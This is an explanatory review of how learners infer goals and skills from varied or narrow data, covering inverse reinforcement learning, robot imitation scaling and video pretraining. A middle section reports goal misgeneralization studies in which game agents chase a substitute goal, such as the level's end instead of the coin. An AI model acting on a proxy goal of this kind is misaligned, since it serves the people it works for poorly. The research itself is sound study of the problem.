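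Suppose the learner also sees behaviour under the same reward function in a second setting, where actions have different consequences or the discount factor is different. The neighbour might announce that the house will go to a charity. Or the learner might watch a second visitor who is far less patient and so cares less about a distant inheritance. In the example with 400 rewards, the learner now has 400 equations and 200 unknowns, since each setting has its own v. One setting is never enough to determine the reward function, but if the two settings differ enough, these equations determine it up to a constant, which doesn't affect behaviour.

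How different two settings need to be depends partly on how precisely behaviour is measured. Cao and colleagues point out that the inferred rewards are unstable when the equations are close to redundant. Watching a cook in two nearly identical kitchens might be enough to identify the cook's reward function in principle, but small errors in the estimated choice probabilities would lead to large errors in the rewards. A larger sample reduces those errors, so in this case more data can partly make up for a lack of diversity, though not if the two settings are exactly the same.

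Stronger assumptions can also replace a second setting. Suppose that rewards depend only on the state and that each action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Call two states linked if the agent could at some point have chosen between them. Cao and colleagues prove that one setting is then enough if and only if chains of links connect all the states. One setting can also be enough when the agent faces a known deadline and its rewards stay the same until then. People behave differently as time runs out, so a single setting with a deadline provides some of the variety that a learner would otherwise need from other settings.

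All of these results depend on an agent that occasionally tries every option. If the commuter had sometimes skipped the river road on a whim, the observer could have seen which road she liked second best without waiting for a closure. A learner can infer much less from someone with a perfectly regular routine, however long it watches.

### Different contexts and imperfect people

Cao and colleagues assume that the reward function stays the same across settings. That assumption fails if values depend on context, as *Data for IRL* maintains. The post compares a discussion of nuclear disarmament with one of Covid-19 measures. Safety matters in both but takes a different form, while freedom matters only in the second, so a learner that had seen only the first would be badly prepared for the second. The post concludes that learners need data from many contexts, and warns against relying on social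 media just because it is easy to collect. Variety might also help a learner separate values from social norms. For example, if Alice acts on a value in one context and ignores it in another, she may only have been following a norm.

A reader commented that context isn't a crucial obstacle, and that it's much harder to deal with people planning badly and not knowing everything an AI system knows. The author agreed that these were probably the hardest problems.

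There is a good theoretical reason to take the reader's side. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, meaning whatever process turns a person's wants into actions, with all its biases. The learner sees only the resulting policy. For any policy and any reward function whatsoever, some planner connects the two. The commuter's behaviour fits all of these explanations:

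- She wants to save time and usually plans well.
- She wants to waste time and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing and simply follows a fixed set of habits.
- Whatever she does in each situation is exactly what she finds rewarding there.

A road closure would not help here, because each explanation accounts for everything she would do, whichever roads are open. More varied settings can remove the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does on her behalf, the evidence can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

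Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that already describes the commuter's policy needs very little extra code to add "and she wants nothing". Reversing both her wants and her planning takes only two minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes what she wants from its opposite. But a realistic explanation has to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment they cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods. A full account of someone's values would have to include the size of such effects for each kind of purchase.

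The argument that the strange explanations are about as simple as any depends on using a reasonable programming language, and the claim that realistic explanations are more complex is a conjecture with informal support. Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People infer what others want all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. The probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in the commuter example relied on the normative assumption that people usually choose what they want. That assumption makes a single closure very informative, and no number of closures would be very informative without it.

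### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In the work described so far, a learner infers a reward function by watching someone else. In *reinforcement learning*, a system receives rewards directly and learns by trial and error which behaviour earns them. A similar ambiguity arises because several goals may earn the same rewards during training. Computer games are good for testing this because researchers can easily generate new levels and change one feature at a time.

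*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced a game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by getting past obstacles to a coin at the far right. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2019) compared training on many levels with training on few across a collection of games called Procgen. Every agent trained for 200 million time steps, on sets that ranged from 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents therefore spent an average of two million steps on each level in the smallest set and 2,000 in the largest.

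In almost every game, agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Every agent had the same amount of experience, so this is strong evidence that agents learn less from a few settings repeated many times than from many different settings. But the experiment measured skill at the games, so it could not show which goal the agents had learned.

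In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

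A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent that isn't seeking the coin will often run into it on the way through a level. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin was in view behind it.

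The 100,000 levels had different obstacles and layouts, but "get the coin" and "get to the end" were always the same thing, just as the river road was always both short and pretty. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in 2% of the training levels, goal misgeneralization became much less common, and larger shares reduced it further. Even 2% can still be many examples, since 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000. The commuter's observer could learn a lot from a single closure because he already had two explanations in mind and knew what each predicted. A network that starts from scratch has to discover the possible explanations as well as choose between them.

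Training doesn't necessarily have to cover every position a reward could take. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner, and it went to that corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. When they gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear during training, the mouse improved, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So an agent can keep pursuing a substitute goal that its training sometimes contradicts, and the amount of variety needed to prevent this differs between games.

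When two goals fit the training equally well, something about the learner determines which one it follows. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. Training favoured neither colour nor shape, but the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Parts of the same agent can also favour different goals. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the first component kept choosing to move right, through the wall, in all 114 trials, while the second gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall.

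In another game, which resembles the Sunday visits, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent had come to treat a means as an end and still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. A person's behaviour could mislead a value learner in the same way if the learner only saw that person in situations where the means was scarce.

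These experiments give direct evidence about which goals agents learn, so they are closer to the question of values than most of the evidence on skill. But the agents were small networks trained on simple games, with no knowledge of what people usually want. Pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about human goals, which might sometimes help it choose more sensibly between goals that fit the new data equally well. That choice would still come from its earlier training and not from the new data.

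### Finding the rare cases that matter

Moving the coin was easy because the researchers already knew what the agents were confusing it with. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how to find levels that expose such a confusion without knowing it in advance. They call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still perform poorly on the intended one.

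Their first theorem explains why ordinary training may neglect these levels. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that training stops once the agent's average score is within ε of the best possible. If distinguishing levels make up no more than a share ε of the training set, an agent can fail all of them and still meet this condition. For example, if ε is 0.02 and 1% of levels are distinguishing, failing all of those levels lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.01. The same would be true with a thousand times as many levels in the same proportions. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and Langosco and colleagues' agents did learn when 2% of levels were distinguishing.

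The proposed remedy is to change which levels the agent sees. An agent's *regret* on a level is the difference between its score and the best possible score there. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary searches for the levels where the agent's regret is largest, and the agent trains on those. If a mouse always heads for the corner, the adversary can raise its regret by putting the cheese elsewhere, and will keep doing so until the mouse learns to follow the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the best possible result on this objective will also be within ε of the best possible average score on any mixture of the available levels. Like Amin and Singh's method of selecting mazes, this training looks for settings that expose what the learner has got wrong.

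In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal when levels that distinguished it from the intended goal were rare. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods made this mistake less often, but these methods didn't always find a policy that met the theorem's condition.

The guarantee also needs two things that are much easier to provide in a maze than in a family's kitchen. First, the designers must be able to produce situations that distinguish the possible goals. If kindness and good manners call for the same behaviour in every situation the designers can produce, the adversary has no distinguishing situation to choose. Second, the reward in those situations must be correct. A program can check whether a mouse has reached the cheese, but when kindness and good manners conflict, someone has to judge what the kind act would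 have been, and people are most likely to disagree about these cases.

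## Robot experiments: more demonstrations or more places

A robot that can pour water in one kitchen may fail in the next because the light is different or the mug is taller. Each demonstration takes a person's time, so robotics researchers have a practical reason to ask whether to collect a fixed number of demonstrations in one place or many. Their experiments measure skill rather than values, but some separate the number of settings from the amount of data more cleanly than almost any other work on the question.

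### Thirty-two places with 120 demonstrations each

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* has the cleanest design. People used a hand-held gripper with a camera on it to demonstrate two tasks. One was to pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and set it down on a red coaster, and the other was to pick up a computer mouse and place it on a mouse pad, facing forwards. For each task, the researchers collected about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places with the same object, with each of 32 objects in the same place, and in each of 32 places with a different object in each. They then trained separate policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places, objects or place-object pairs, using between 1/32 and all of the demonstrations from each.

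Each policy had 40 trials, all in new places or on new objects. A tester gave every step of the task 0 to 3 points, which the researchers converted to a score out of 1. The policies alternated in random order from identical starting positions, and the tester didn't know which one was running. The whole project took more than 40,000 demonstrations and 15,000 trials.

The table gives the scores for pouring in new places with new objects. The policies in each row learned from roughly the same total number of demonstrations. The blanks are combinations that would have needed more than 120 demonstrations in one place.

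| Total demonstrations | 2 places | 4 places | 8 places | 16 places | 32 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 230 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| About 460 | | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| About 910 | | | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| About 1,820 | | | | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Extra demonstrations in the same places added very little. With 16 places, the score stayed at about 0.77 when the number of demonstrations quadrupled. About 460 demonstrations from 32 places worked as well as 1,820 from 16, and slightly better in the mouse task (0.85 against 0.79).

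The top row is an exception. With about 230 demonstrations in total, the policy trained in 32 places had only seven from each, and it did worse than the policy trained in eight places. In the mouse task, the policy trained in 16 places also did better than the one trained in 32 at this total. With only 40 trials per policy, differences of this size could be chance, but they suggest that a learner needs a few examples from each setting before more settings help.

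When the researchers used all the demonstrations, the shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a *power law*:

1 − score = β × (number of settings)^α

Here β and α are constants fitted to the data, and α is negative. For the mouse task with new places and objects, α is about −0.68, judging by the scores, so each doubling of the number of settings removed about 38% of the remaining shortfall. The researchers calculate that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own object. They fitted only six data points and haven't tested the prediction.

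The total number of demonstrations predicted performance much less well. In a separate experiment with 16 places and four objects in each, the researchers raised the total from 64 to 6,400. The correlation between the logarithms of the shortfall and the total was −0.62 for pouring and −0.79 for the mouse, whereas a perfect power law would have given −1. The pouring score was 0.76 with 200 demonstrations and 0.73 with 6,400.

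Performance levelled off at about 400 demonstrations with 8 places, 800 with 16 and 1,600 with 32, or roughly 50 per place. This is the pattern to expect if the number of places limits performance, as in the formula for groups. The collectors varied the starting positions of the gripper and the objects, so repeated recordings of the same movement don't explain the plateau. However, the tasks were fairly simple, and the researchers expect that harder ones may need more demonstrations per place.

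Using several objects in each place helped when there were few places. With 16 places it did not help with pouring, for which Amirian and colleagues report a score of 0.74 with one object per place and 0.73 with four. They therefore recommend visiting as many places as possible, with one object and 50 demonstrations in each. They tried this on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, for which four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Success rates in new places were 87.5% for towels and 90% for the charger, compared with 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. Results varied between places, and in one of the eight test places the pouring policy succeeded in only two of its five trials.

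### The part that pretraining plays

These results depended on both pretraining and fine-tuning the vision model. Every policy in the main experiments processed images with DINOv2, a model pretrained on a large image collection, which the researchers then fine-tuned on the demonstrations. Without the pretraining, the pouring score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. The score was 0.00 when they left the pretrained network unchanged, and 0.72 when they adjusted it only through a small set of added weights.

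Data from 32 places was enough to adapt a pretrained visual network, but far too little to train a large one from scratch. The researchers trained only their largest visual network from scratch, and a smaller one might have done better. Similarly, even if a model can learn one value from a certain number of situations, that number could be far too low for a value that its earlier training covered badly.

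*π0.5* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a related test of a model that controls wheeled robots with two arms. For this test, the researchers pretrained the model on data from other kinds of robot and then trained separate versions on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. They chose the length of training so that each version trained on the same number of different samples. They then tested every version on four chores in mock homes that were not in the training data: putting dishes in a sink, packing items into a drawer, putting away laundry and making a bed.

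Performance generally improved with the number of training locations. The version trained in 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test homes, so training in many other homes could replace training in the home where the robot would work. The comparison also supports narrow data when it comes from that home, because such data was about as useful as data from 104 other locations.

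Both results again relied on earlier training. Without the data from other robots, the control and the 104-location version did significantly worse, especially the 104-location version, which had never seen the test homes. Each new home also brought new household items, so the number of locations was not the only thing that changed. When the researchers asked the robot to pick up a named object, training in more locations helped with both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of object, though performance improved more slowly on the unfamiliar ones.

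### Which kinds of variety help

"More variety" could mean more rooms, tasks, robots or people, and these don't all have the same effect. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, compared several of them. Some of the researchers work for AgiBot, the company that makes the robot they used. They took three samples of equal size from a collection of more than a million demonstrations:

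- all-round variety, with a tenth of the demonstrations of every task
- few tasks, with only the tenth of tasks most relevant to the tests
- few scenes, with only a tenth of the scenarios, such as a kitchen counter or a dining table

They pretrained one model on each sample, fine-tuned all three on the same data and tested them on wiping a table, folding shorts, pouring water and making a sandwich. The average scores were 0.46 with all-round variety, 0.36 with few tasks and 0.33 with few scenes. The most varied sample led to the highest score even though only 59% of its demonstrations involved the skills in the tests, compared with 71% in the sample with few tasks. In new surroundings with new objects, scores were 0.13 points lower with few scenes and 0.08 points lower with few tasks than with all-round variety.

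Earlier work had suggested the same. Amirian and colleagues cite an experiment with the robot model RT-1 in which removing a quarter of the tasks, but only 3% of the data, harmed generalisation as much as removing 49% of the data. More data still helps when the tasks are varied. When Shi and colleagues kept the full range of tasks and raised the number of demonstrations from 100,000 to a million, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.58.

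Variety in the robots themselves seemed less important. Shi and colleagues compared a model pretrained on one type of robot with a model pretrained on 22 types, and fine-tuned both on a simulated arm that appeared only in the second model's pretraining data. The model pretrained on 22 types did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were equal with 250, and the model pretrained on one type did better with more. This shows that a model can do without many types of robot. But the two pretraining collections also differed in quality and consistency, so it is still unclear whether more types would have helped if the data had been equally good.

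Differences between demonstrators can make a policy worse. Suppose two people move a slice of bread along the same path, but one moves twice as fast. The policies take a picture as input and predict a fixed number of future movements. From the same picture, the slower demonstration trains the policy to get halfway along the path in that many movements, and the faster one trains it to reach the end. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to predict the usual speed for each picture, then stretched or compressed the demonstrations to match it. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as they got from 2.5 times as much pretraining data.

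They left differences in the path alone, because passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right can both be good ways to do the same task. They also didn't compare a few demonstrators with many, and one person's speed varies too, so the experiment isn't direct evidence against using more people. An older study that Amirian and colleagues cite comes closer to such evidence. In it, 300 demonstrations from six operators produced a less successful robot than 200 from one experienced operator. But the six differed in skill, so the extra variety came with worse demonstrations.

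Learning values differs most from learning a skill in how it should treat differences between demonstrators. Everyone who demonstrates the sandwich task wants the same sandwich, so differences in speed are mostly a nuisance. But a person may pour slowly because a frail guest is holding the mug, and a method that evens out the speed would remove the evidence of her care. Nobody can list in advance which differences between people are noise and which express what they value. The study with 32 places doesn't help to separate them, because its researchers varied the places and objects but advised collectors to standardise their movements.

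Data from many settings can also lack variety. Developers of general-purpose robots often pool data from many smaller collections. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) reports that robots learn shortcuts from such data when each collection is narrow and the collections differ sharply. For example, if one laboratory films only cup-stacking in front of a blue wall and another films only drawers in front of a white wall, a robot can choose its task by looking at the wall. Adding a third laboratory with its own wall and task would add a setting but leave the shortcut in place. To remove it, someone has to film both tasks in front of both walls.

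Closely related examples can be useful if they vary something the robot should ignore. In *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025), the success rate in tests with changed camera perspectives rose from 0.27 to 0.43 when the number of training environments increased from 100 to 10,000. With 10,000 environments, it rose from 0.38 to 0.48 when the number of altered versions of each state increased from 5 to 20. Those versions are strongly correlated because they show the same state, but they differ in ways the robot should ignore.

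Two further studies build on the work with places and objects. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) extends its design from one category of object to many. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), which simulates a prosthetic hand, adding rooms and objects together helped more than adding either alone, though the gains from new objects shrank after about 75 objects.

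### Experts rarely show how to recover

Expert demonstrations from many places can still contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake, because experts make few mistakes.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose a policy copies an expert and, in the situations that the expert meets, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. In the worst case, its first mistake takes it into a situation that no demonstration covers, and it then gets everything wrong until the end of the task. If the task has T steps, there are T chances to make that first mistake, each with a probability of at most ε, and each can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

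T²ε

A policy that errs once in a thousand steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task if it always stayed in familiar situations. The bound is 10 mistakes for that task and 40 for one twice as long.

More demonstrations may not help, because they cover the same situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this with a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that steers badly falls off. When a person demonstrated more laps, the learner still fell off about as often. The laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge.

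The same thing happened in a version of Super Mario Bros., although the game generates its stages at random and the learner's data covered many of them. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The learner sometimes ended up pressed against an obstacle, where it had never seen the expert, and stayed there. The variety of stages didn't give the learner examples of the situations that its own mistakes created.

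Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the demonstrations.
2. The learner tries the task itself, and the expert records what they would have done in each situation that the learner reaches.
3. The learner adds these answers to its dataset, trains on all of it and tries again.

After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off. In theory, the extra loss from the learner's mistakes now grows in proportion to uTε, where T is the length of the task, ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert then takes over. If an expert could always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee requires an expert who answers questions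 throughout training and a policy that can do well on all the situations in the dataset.

DAgger's data is still correlated, since it may all come from one track. It works because the learner's mistakes determine which situations the expert labels. This resembles the search for levels with high regret, but it doesn't require a separate search.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later proved that errors don't have to grow with the square of the task's length, even without DAgger. Their learner receives n complete demonstrations of H steps each and chooses the policy that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

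8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward that one attempt can earn and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner considers. With a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 demonstrations are enough to guarantee a shortfall of no more than a tenth of R. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length of the task. If R stays the same however long the task is, for example because only the final result counts, the length has no effect.

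The proof treats a whole demonstration as one example and uses the probability that the learner would depart from the expert anywhere in it. The learner and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the probability that they disagree at some point is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. The older argument measured errors step by step on the expert's path, and accounting for the learner ending up somewhere else added the extra factor of T.

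The bound depends on the number of demonstrations, not the number of recorded steps. Foster and colleagues point out that longer demonstrations contain more data but may not reduce the error at each step, because the steps can depend on one another. They also prove that when every step can earn a reward, no method can improve on their result by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even a method that can keep consulting the expert.

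The new result is consistent with what happened to the kart. Foster and colleagues mainly analysed learners that could reproduce the expert's behaviour exactly. The kart's learner probably couldn't match a human driver exactly, because it calculated steering as a weighted sum of pixel values from a small picture. The strongest version of the theorem requires an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random, as people seem to, the number of demonstrations required can still grow with the square of the task's length. The theorem also covers only attempts in the same environment as the demonstrations, so it doesn't guarantee good performance in a new kitchen.

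Recovery matters for values because people often show what they care about after something has gone wrong. A learner that has watched only considerate hosts will have seen few apologies and may not know what to do after upsetting a guest. Long, unedited recordings of one family are more likely to include a quarrel and a reconciliation than short, polished demonstrations from many families. This may be an advantage, though the robot experiments don't test it.

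Robots can also practise recovery by themselves. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, a model that uses reinforcement learning to improve from its own experience. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most of the known patterns in robot learning describe training before deployment or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't directly describe a robot that keeps adding to its abilities while it works, as a household robot would over years with one family.

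### The coaster next to the mug

The experiment with 32 places shows that a skill can transfer to new places, but it wasn't designed to test whether the robot learned what the demonstrators wanted. In the pouring task, every place had the same red coaster about ten centimetres to the right of the mug, so "put the bottle on the coaster" and "put the bottle ten centimetres to the right of the mug" required the same movement in every demonstration. The tests used the same arrangement, so a robot with either goal could get full marks. Similarly, an agent in the original CoinRun levels could succeed by running to the right. Moving the coaster might distinguish the two goals, but adding another place with the same arrangement wouldn't.

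The experiment was even further from measuring whether the robot had learned the purpose of pouring. The bottle's cap stayed on during the tests, so no water came out, and the testers gave points for getting the mouth of the bottle over the mug. A person who wanted to give a guest a drink would stop if the mug were full or if the guest put a hand over it. To learn that, the robot would need to see a demonstrator decide not to pour. A few such examples in one kitchen could teach it more about the demonstrator's purpose than successful pours in a thousand more kitchens.

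## Video experiments: one long recording or many images

Several computer vision groups have trained one network on a long video and another on a large collection of separate pictures, and compared the two. These experiments can show what a learner gains from hours of unbroken recording, which research on robots that learn from short demonstrations can't. The choice is similar to one between 10,000 frames of one family's dinner and photographs of 100 families. But these networks learn to recognise what is in a picture, so the results are only indirect evidence about learning values.

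### One walk against 1.3 million photographs

The best evidence that one recording can replace a varied collection of images comes from Venkataramanan and colleagues, who trained a network on about 200,000 frames from a video of a nearly two-hour walk through Venice. They compared it with a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used no labels to train either network at this stage.

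A common method for learning from unlabelled pictures, called DINO, makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it and changing its colours. It then trains the network to describe both copies in the same way. Venkataramanan and colleagues' method, DoRA, adds object tracking:

1. It takes a clip of eight frames, each a second apart. It keeps two versions of the network: a *student*, which training corrects directly, and a *teacher*, whose parameters are a running average of the student's.
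2. The teacher processes the first frame. It has six components called attention heads, which tend to emphasise different parts of the picture. The method picks three at random and combines the parts that each one emphasises into a description of a possible object.
3. These descriptions often overlap, so an algorithm reassigns the parts of the picture until the three descriptions cover separate regions.
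4. In each later frame, the method looks for the parts that best match each description. It can follow a bicycle this way even as it passes behind a traffic light.
5. The method masks everything in a frame except one tracked object. The student sees the masked frame, the teacher sees the whole frame, and training pushes the student's output towards the teacher's.

As the bicycle turns or moves into shadow, the network gets several different views of it without anyone having to label it.

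Venkataramanan and colleagues then fine-tuned both networks on labelled pictures. In one test, the networks marked which category each part of a picture belongs to and were scored on how well the marked regions overlapped the true ones. The network trained on the walk scored 35.4 out of 100, and the one trained on ImageNet scored 33.9. In a test of finding objects, the walk network scored 39.5 and the ImageNet network 39.9. A network with no earlier training scored 25.1 on the first test and 28.6 on the second, so one walk was about as useful for these tests as a collection with more than six times as many pictures.

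Part of this success came from the training method. The ImageNet network had been trained with DINO, and a network trained on the walk with DINO scored 32.4 at marking regions, below ImageNet's 33.9. A network trained on ImageNet with a version of DoRA without tracking scored 35.8, slightly above the walk's 35.4. When the methods were similar, training on the single video came close to training on the photographs but didn't beat it.

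Fine-tuning also gave both networks thousands of varied pictures before the test. In a stricter test, the researchers left each network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using ImageNet's categories. The network trained on the walk got 45.4% right, compared with 71.4% for DINO trained on ImageNet. This test favours the ImageNet network, since its training pictures come from the same collection. But fine-tuning each whole network on ImageNet's varied, labelled photographs almost closed the gap, with scores of 80.8% and 81.3%. A narrow recording may therefore be a good starting point only for a learner that will later see many varied examples.

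Training on all ten videos gave 45.3% in the stricter test, no better than Venice alone. Most of the ten are city walks, so they may all lack the same things, such as the animals that make up many of ImageNet's categories. But the extra videos helped in other tests after fine-tuning, raising the score for marking regions from 35.4 to 36.9 and accuracy at recognising kinds of flower from 94.0% to 98.7%.

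### Does the walk work because it is continuous or because it is varied?

Venkataramanan and colleagues also trained networks on the same amount of other video. The table gives the percentage each network got right in the stricter ImageNet test. (DoRA's score for Venice is slightly lower here than in the main results.)

| Training video | DINO | DoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through Venice | 33.8 | 44.5 |
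| Ten-second clips of many activities | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| First-person recordings in kitchens | 38.6 | 41.8 |
| A romantic film | 34.9 | 35.3 |

With DINO, which ignores the connection between frames, the walk scored worst of the four and the short, varied clips scored best. Tracking raised the walk's score by 10.7 points and the clips' score by only 2.3. So continuity is useful to a learner that can follow objects through time, but is mostly repetition for one that can't.

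The film provides the cleanest test of continuity. Tracking fails when the film cuts from one shot to another, so the researchers trained another network only on clips that didn't cross a cut. It scored 39.8, compared with 35.3 for the earlier network, although both were trained on the same film.

This still left the film 4.7 points behind the walk, a gap that cuts can't explain but variety might. An object detector found 703 kinds of object in one of the walks, 373 in kitchen footage of the same length and 259 in one film. The kitchen recordings had almost no cuts either, but they scored 2.7 points less than the walk. However, the videos also differed in lighting and camera movement, so these comparisons can't show how much of the difference came from variety. The walk's score probably depended on both continuity, which let the method collect many views of each object, and variety, which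 provided enough objects to learn from.

A film of one family's dinner has the first property but mostly lacks the second, because it would show the same few kinds of help over and over.

### Learning from one child's view

A walk through a tourist city is more varied than most people's days. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2023) used more ordinary recordings, from head cameras worn by three young children. The children wore the cameras over periods of 17 to 24 months, between the ages of 6 and 31 months, usually for one or two hours a week. Orhan and Lake trained a separate network on each child's video and another on all three children's videos combined.

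They used nine tests, including recognising everyday objects, recognising places and marking regions of a picture. For most tests, they left the network unchanged and trained one simple layer on top of it. The table gives average scores as a percentage of what the same kind of network scored when trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training video | Hours | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Child S | 194 | 69.7% |
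| Child A | 141 | 66.5% |
| Child Y | 137 | 64.5% |
| All three children | 472 | 70.2% |
| Long head-camera recordings from adults | 200 | 65.6% |
| Short YouTube clips of many activities | 200 | 74.5% |

An untrained network scored 18.6%, so the network learned a great deal from even one child's recordings. A network trained on a tenth of ImageNet did no better than the one trained on child S's recordings. But a network trained on about as many hours of short, varied clips scored nearly five points higher than one trained on a single child's recordings. Scores varied a lot between the nine tests, so a different set of tests might change or even reverse that gap.

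Adding two more children and 278 more hours to child S's recordings raised the score by only half a point, which resembles the result with ten walks. The formula for groups predicts gains from extra groups only if they come from the population of interest, but most of the test pictures were photographs from the internet. A second toddler's home may lack many of the same things as the first toddler's. A learner may gain little from a few more sources of the same kind if that kind is unrepresentative.

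The networks trained on children's recordings were also more sensitive to backgrounds than the one trained on ImageNet. One test used 50 objects filmed against 11 backgrounds, six for training the classifier and five for testing it. Orhan and Lake suggest that a network may have to see objects against many backgrounds before it can separate the two. Networks trained on small parts of ImageNet had a similar weakness, so long recordings aren't the only possible cause. A learner that had only seen people comfort each other in one living room might similarly treat the sofa as part of comforting.

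Vong and colleagues (2024) used recordings from the same collection to study how a network might learn words from what a child sees and hears. Earlier studies of this kind relied on written transcripts, mostly for part of one child's recordings. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to increase the available data sevenfold, and built separate training and test sets for all three children. Repeating the study for each child can show whether a result depends on one unusual household, which pooling the children's data would conceal.

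### When one life is enough

*Unique Lives, Shared World* (Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network could learn about three-dimensional space, which is the same in everybody's life, from one person's video. The method takes two overlapping views of a scene, hides most of one, and trains the network to fill in the hidden parts with help from the other. To do this well, the network has to learn how a scene changes when the viewer moves.

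The researchers trained 20 networks, each on a different "life", and compared them with a network trained on 30 hours of short, varied clips. A life could be one person's cooking, one city walk or a week of someone's daily activities. The weekly recordings were the longest, at 30 to 38 hours per person.

With about 30 hours of video, the networks trained on one person's week nearly matched or beat the one trained on varied clips at judging distances in indoor pictures and at matching points between two pictures of the same scene. The network trained on varied clips was clearly better in another distance test, which used a wider range of rooms and camera positions. Varied clips also gave better results in most cases when the training videos were short. Training on all 850 hours of the clips produced a better network than training on any of the 30-hour sets.

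The formula for groups suggests why video from one person's life could work so well here. Visual perspective works the same way in every home, so a model can learn a lot about it from one source. A week in one household may still be far too little to learn which guests expect a second helping.

A long recording didn't help when it lacked suitable changes of view. Han and colleagues trained four more networks, each on a different hour-long recording, which showed a software tutorial, a fixed view of a room, a surveillance camera's view of a street or a video game. These networks matched two views in ways that had almost nothing in common with those of a network trained on a large, varied collection. The networks trained on city walks had begun to match views similarly to that network after about half an hour. The four recordings differed from the walks in several respects, so the experiment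 doesn't show which difference mattered most.

### Why frames in order are harder to learn from

Venkataramanan and colleagues trained the Venice network on clips drawn at random from the walk, and went through the whole video 100 times. A system that learns as it watches, such as a household robot at a dinner, would not have this advantage. It would get each moment once, in order, unless it stored the recording.

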